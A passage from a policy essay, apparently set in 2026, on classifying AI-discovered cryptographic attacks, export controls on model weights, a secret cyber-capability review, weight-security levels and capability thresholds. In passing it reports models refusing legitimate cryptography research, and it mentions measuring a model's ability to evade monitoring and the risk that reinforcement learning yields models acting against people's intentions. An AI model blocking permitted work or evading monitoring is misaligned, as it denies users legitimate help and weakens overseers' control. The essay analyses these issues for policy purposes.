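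The agency was also considering lasting rules, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry might need a security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency might see significant findings first, and commercial users might lose the ability to use AI to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The legal basis is just as unclear. A flaw in a cipher isn't Restricted Data, and officials could classify the companies' discoveries in the ordinary way only if the companies did the work for the government, perhaps under contract. Such contracts might explain why one of the Reuters sources described a worry that some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work. The effect on them would be much like born secrecy, even without a statute.

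For now, the arrangement resembles what physicists did, without being asked by the government, before the Atomic Energy Act. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes how Leo Szilard and others, worried about Nazi Germany, began in 1939 to ask colleagues not to publish on nuclear fission. By June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing papers, and authors who withheld theirs could later publish them with the original date and so keep the credit.

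Withholding papers worked surprisingly well in one case. The withheld papers included measurements showing that graphite would suit a reactor. German scientists made the same measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But a Russian physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped publishing on the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the work had become secret.

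In 2026 nobody has to infer from silence that there is something to find, because the NSA has announced it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods, is affected. Defenders needed the warning, but it also gave rival code-breakers a good idea of where to look.

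### Holding back a result or holding back the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that discoverers should be careful about how they disclose an attack. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research means less reason for trust. She also doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories, and argues that a slowdown at home wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

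Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and others who don't share it have reached similar conclusions. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources pointed out that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

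Others think the government should decide. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to determine who sees what and when. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested reserving some dangerous AI capabilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

Their case is strongest for keeping a particular attack secret for a limited time. Organisations can't replace their encryption quickly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027, and publishing the method would expose everyone who is slower. Born secrecy would be a poor way to provide that time, because Restricted Data stays secret until someone declassifies it, while the need to hide an attack shrinks as people stop using the cipher. That need never quite disappears, since foreign governments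 are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

A ban on looking for attacks is harder to defend. On 8 December Anthropic announced that customers may not use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards will affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. Very few people do cryptographic research, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the safeguards will affect those who do. Anthropic concedes that they may block harmless work in number theory and the design of new cryptography.

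Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that the restrictions will hinder repairs, because engineers could use the same models to understand an attack and choose a replacement. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while academics and start-ups go without. He thinks the NSA could end up stifling independent research, which it has wanted to do at times over the past half century. That prediction depends on rules nobody has finalised, but some of his colleagues had already found that models refused work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

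### Attacks that no training document contained

Grading the training data would not have prevented any of this. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and, as the joint statement puts it, "have always existed". Before the models found them, there may have been no record of them for a developer to come across or an official to grade.

Leaving papers on known attacks out of the training data might not make a model much worse at finding new ones, because a model probably learns much of what code-breaking requires from number theory and algebra, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro learned much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming. Removing number theory and algebra as well might work, but the model would then be bad at mathematics and of little use to the people designing better ciphers.

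A data grade could still help after the discovery. The attack is now recorded in a file, and the holder knows what the file contains and where it is, which is seldom true of graded data in a web crawl. Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their research logs out of the next training corpus and the examples they use to train smaller models. That would stop a later model from learning the attack from those files, though a model at least as capable as the first might find it again.

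## Grading weights by what the model can do

A state that fears what a model might discover could grade the finished weights by capability and ignore the training data. The United States has tried this since 2025, first by counting the computation used in training and then with a secret test of hacking skill.

### A licence for closed weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced controls on advanced chips and some model weights. The announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), limited the weights control to "certain closed" models. A new entry on the export control list, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about three months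 to do that many.

*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes a rule that required companies to get a licence to send such weights abroad, except to recipients based in allied and partner countries. An American developer could have installed its best model for a Japanese carmaker without a licence, but would have needed one for a Brazilian carmaker.

4E091 exempted published weights, so a developer could have published a model more easily than it could have installed it for one customer in Brazil. The same is true under China's draft export catalogue, which also has a threshold of 10^26 operations. The exemption is easier to defend than it looks, because few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid paperwork. But it meant that 4E091 did more to protect an American lead in closed models than to keep any particular ability from dangerous people.

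The rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole framework, arguing that the framework would stifle innovation and offend the many countries placed in a lower tier. No developer needed a licence under 4E091, so nobody learned how well the control would have worked.

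### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

The second attempt grades models by what they can do. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review that works roughly like this:

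1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
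4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft would have allowed 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing a compulsory licence.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily comply otherwise. Item 4E091 had restricted only the transfer of weights, but the June directive, since lifted, also stopped people from sending the models questions.

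On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of to the public as planned. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, argues that a review is voluntary "in name only" when a company has just seen a competitor's product disappear. OpenAI's behaviour supports that argument, since it complied with the request even though, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), it objected to this kind of access becoming the long-term default.

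The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) noted then, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Chinese companies have a similar problem with unpublished guides to important data. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

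A developer can at least ask for a decision. There is a good reason to hide the benchmark's questions, since they could show attackers which techniques worry the government and let developers train for the test. But the government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how to appeal without revealing the questions. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules.

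### Security to match the label

Grading weights does not stop anyone from stealing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of what would. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the data centre, and defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
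|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

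Each level includes the protections of those below it. The lower levels consist mostly of good corporate security. At the higher levels, a developer has to keep few copies of the weights, give very few people access to them, and run them on hardware that limits how much data can leave. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 could not yet be achieved and would take years of work and help from intelligence agencies.

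The levels show why the grade and the security have to match. If officials label a model too dangerous for a hostile state to have but the developer keeps it at SL2, an ordinary state operation could still steal it. The label might also help the thieves decide which file to take. Classified government networks have much stronger protection than most companies, but that protection helps little if the developer keeps the same weights on a commercial cloud, because a thief would target the copy that is easier to reach.

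Strong security is also hard to combine with selling the model. A research model can sit in one isolated building, but a model with hundreds of millions of users has to run in many data centres, and engineers need access to fix it when it breaks. A state that demanded SL5 for a popular chatbot would in effect be asking the developer to withdraw it. None of the levels stops customers from training a student model on the answers they have paid for, although usage limits can slow them down.

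### Whether American law would allow it

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two powers the United States might want. One is the power to run a licensing system, in which developers would need approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer it through an interface. The other is the power to classify AI research, so that nobody could publish a dangerous method until the government declassified it.

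Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, much as cryptographers discussed Daniel Bernstein's encryption code, but they don't discuss a trillion parameters one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The appeals judges in Bernstein's case did not extend protection to object code, but their decision never became binding, so the comparison is only a guide to what another court might do.

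Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive in court even if weights count as speech. Courts allow some schemes that require permission before publication, if the procedure properly safeguards the people it restricts. Classifying research would be much harder to defend, because it would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A paper on a more efficient training method would rarely meet that test, because any harm would come much later and through other people's decisions.

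Both powers would need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, and no existing statute gives an agency general control over AI models. The legal journal Just Security likewise argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without statutory backing. The June directive shows that officials can still do a lot with old export powers before a court considers them. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, since an agency might finish defining a dangerous model after developers have moved on to the next generation.

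Their precedent for classifying research is the Atomic Energy Act, which has a category called Restricted Data. They note that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have one, though they accept that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. The precedent is weaker than this record suggests, because AI requires no physical input as hard to obtain as plutonium, and thousands of companies own advanced chips. Enforcement has also been limited. Prosecutors usually charge people who leak nuclear secrets under the Espionage Act instead, and often avoid a trial because it could reveal more than the leak did.

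The treatment of weights also faces good objections. Researchers do publish weights to communicate, for example so that others can check an experiment or study how a network represents an idea. Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model. A ban on publishing a model would prevent a lot of such text, and a judge might care about that even if a human reader can't understand the numbers in the file. Requiring a licence to send closed weights to a foreign customer raises fewer of these problems because the developer isn't trying to publish anything. 4E091's exemption for published weights therefore left a gap in the rule but made it easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge.

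### Testing the compute threshold

The number of training operations has advantages as a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training starts, nobody needs to agree on what counts as dangerous, and an inspector can estimate it from the chips used and the training time. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an excellent first filter for deciding which models a law should cover.

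In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes the figure to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) explains that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

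Item 4E091 would therefore have missed most of one leading developer's 2026 models, though it might have caught the most capable ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations and some of the weaker Opus models less. In that case the threshold would partly work, but only for now. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 would take about 10^25 two years later.

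A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but the rule would then cover more and more developers, including universities and companies with harmless products. The rule would also have to specify how to count distillation, where a student model may need very little computation because its teacher has already used so much, and whether the teacher's computation should be included.

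The threshold also depends on secrecy about methods. As backslashN notes, one plan for an international agreement assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computation than the planners thought, that assumption fails sooner, which strengthens the case for classifying research and weakens the case for counting operations. But classifying research is harder legally, because algorithms are the part of AI that courts are most likely to protect.

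### What could replace compute

One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures and suggested that developers agree not to cross limits based on loss and other measures until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's curve, but described three drawbacks.

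Pre-training loss does not measure what a model learns after pre-training. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal score of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A developer could also change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pre-training alone would also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

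| Measure | When the developer knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Before training | The same ability needs fewer operations each year |
| Pretraining loss | After pre-training | Misses reinforcement learning, easy to manipulate |
| Rank among current models | After testing | A rival's release can change it overnight |
| Tests of dangerous skills | After training | Results depend on the tools and effort of the testers |

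Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what worries governments, but testers are struggling to keep up. The evaluation group METR reported this difficulty in a November 2026 study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to RUSI, developers themselves describe many of their tests as harmless stand-ins for real attacks, with results that depend on the software around the model.

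Tests of particular skills still seem the best basis for a grade, with a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models must be tested. A general score would be too crude. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, led the open models overall in December 2026 even though Moonshot had deliberately made it worse at hacking. Unlike a limit on training operations, a grade based on hacking tests gives other developers a reason to do this too.

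The tests should also depend on how the developer plans to provide the model. Before they grade a model for publication, testers should try removing its safeguards and training it further, as anyone who downloaded it could. For a model behind an interface, it makes more sense to test what a determined customer can get past the developer's filters. The same weights could then pass for interface access and fail for publication, which is probably the right result for many frontier models. The weakness of this approach is that by the time testers discover that a model deserves a high grade, its weights already exist, perhaps on machines with security suited to a lower grade.

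### How long the secrecy would last

A grade can keep an ability scarce only until someone else publishes a model with the same ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this period by finding the first public closed model that had matched each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. Three earlier open models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights were released on 1 December.

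The gap was wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3, the leading open model for hacking, with earlier closed models. The estimate predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may be slightly out of date.

Both estimates start when a closed model becomes public, but a developer has its best models before then. Charts Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the newest scored well above anything the company sold. The August model had been private for at least three months. Adding three months to each gap suggests that secrecy lasts roughly six months for general ability and nine or ten months for hacking.

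Theft would shorten these periods. Withholding the model altogether might lengthen them, since competitors couldn't train on its answers. If Moonshot caught up partly by training on Claude's answers, as the American science adviser alleges, the gap between open models and an unreleased one would be larger than the gap Raschka measured. The difference is hard to estimate because other developers have also improved through their own research.

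A few months can be very useful if software companies use them to fix the flaws that a new model finds, before criminals have a similar model. This is the main purpose of early access for trusted partners. A 30-day government review takes about a third of the 93-day lead, and the 90 days in the May draft would have taken nearly all of it, unless the delay also held back competitors who learn from the released model. For hazards that nobody can patch, such as advice on making a virus more dangerous, a six-month delay achieves much less.

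Officials usually classify documents for years, but a capability grade should probably lapse once a comparable open model is available, because after that it restricts only the people who obey it. Washington could try to delay that point by banning open weights. It debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban on American open models would have done little to delay it, because the best open models then came from China.

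### Researchers, allies and outside scrutiny

The June directive gives some idea of the harm a strict grade would do. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost the right to use models they may have helped to build. An American AI company that had to exclude foreign researchers for long would lose many of its best people, and some would presumably take their knowledge to a competitor abroad.

Allies learned that they could lose a frontier model without warning because of a decision they had no part in. RUSI expects this to strengthen demands for home-grown models in Europe and to push poorer countries towards Chinese open models, which Singapore's national programme already uses. A hospital in Lyon choosing a model for the next five years may well prefer a slightly worse one that nobody can switch off. The exception for allies in 4E091 addressed this risk better than the directive did, although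 it left out most of the world.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers claim. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. If the state had classified the evidence, METR might not have been able to publish even its conclusions.

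Some of this harm is avoidable. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and a law on graded models could give evaluators the same right. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to test them, under powers published in the AI Act. An American system could likewise clear outside evaluators to test graded weights, but a clearance requirement would exclude most academics and nearly all foreigners. It is unclear whether the unpublished framework allows developers to share covered models with other governments, whose institutes do some of the best testing.
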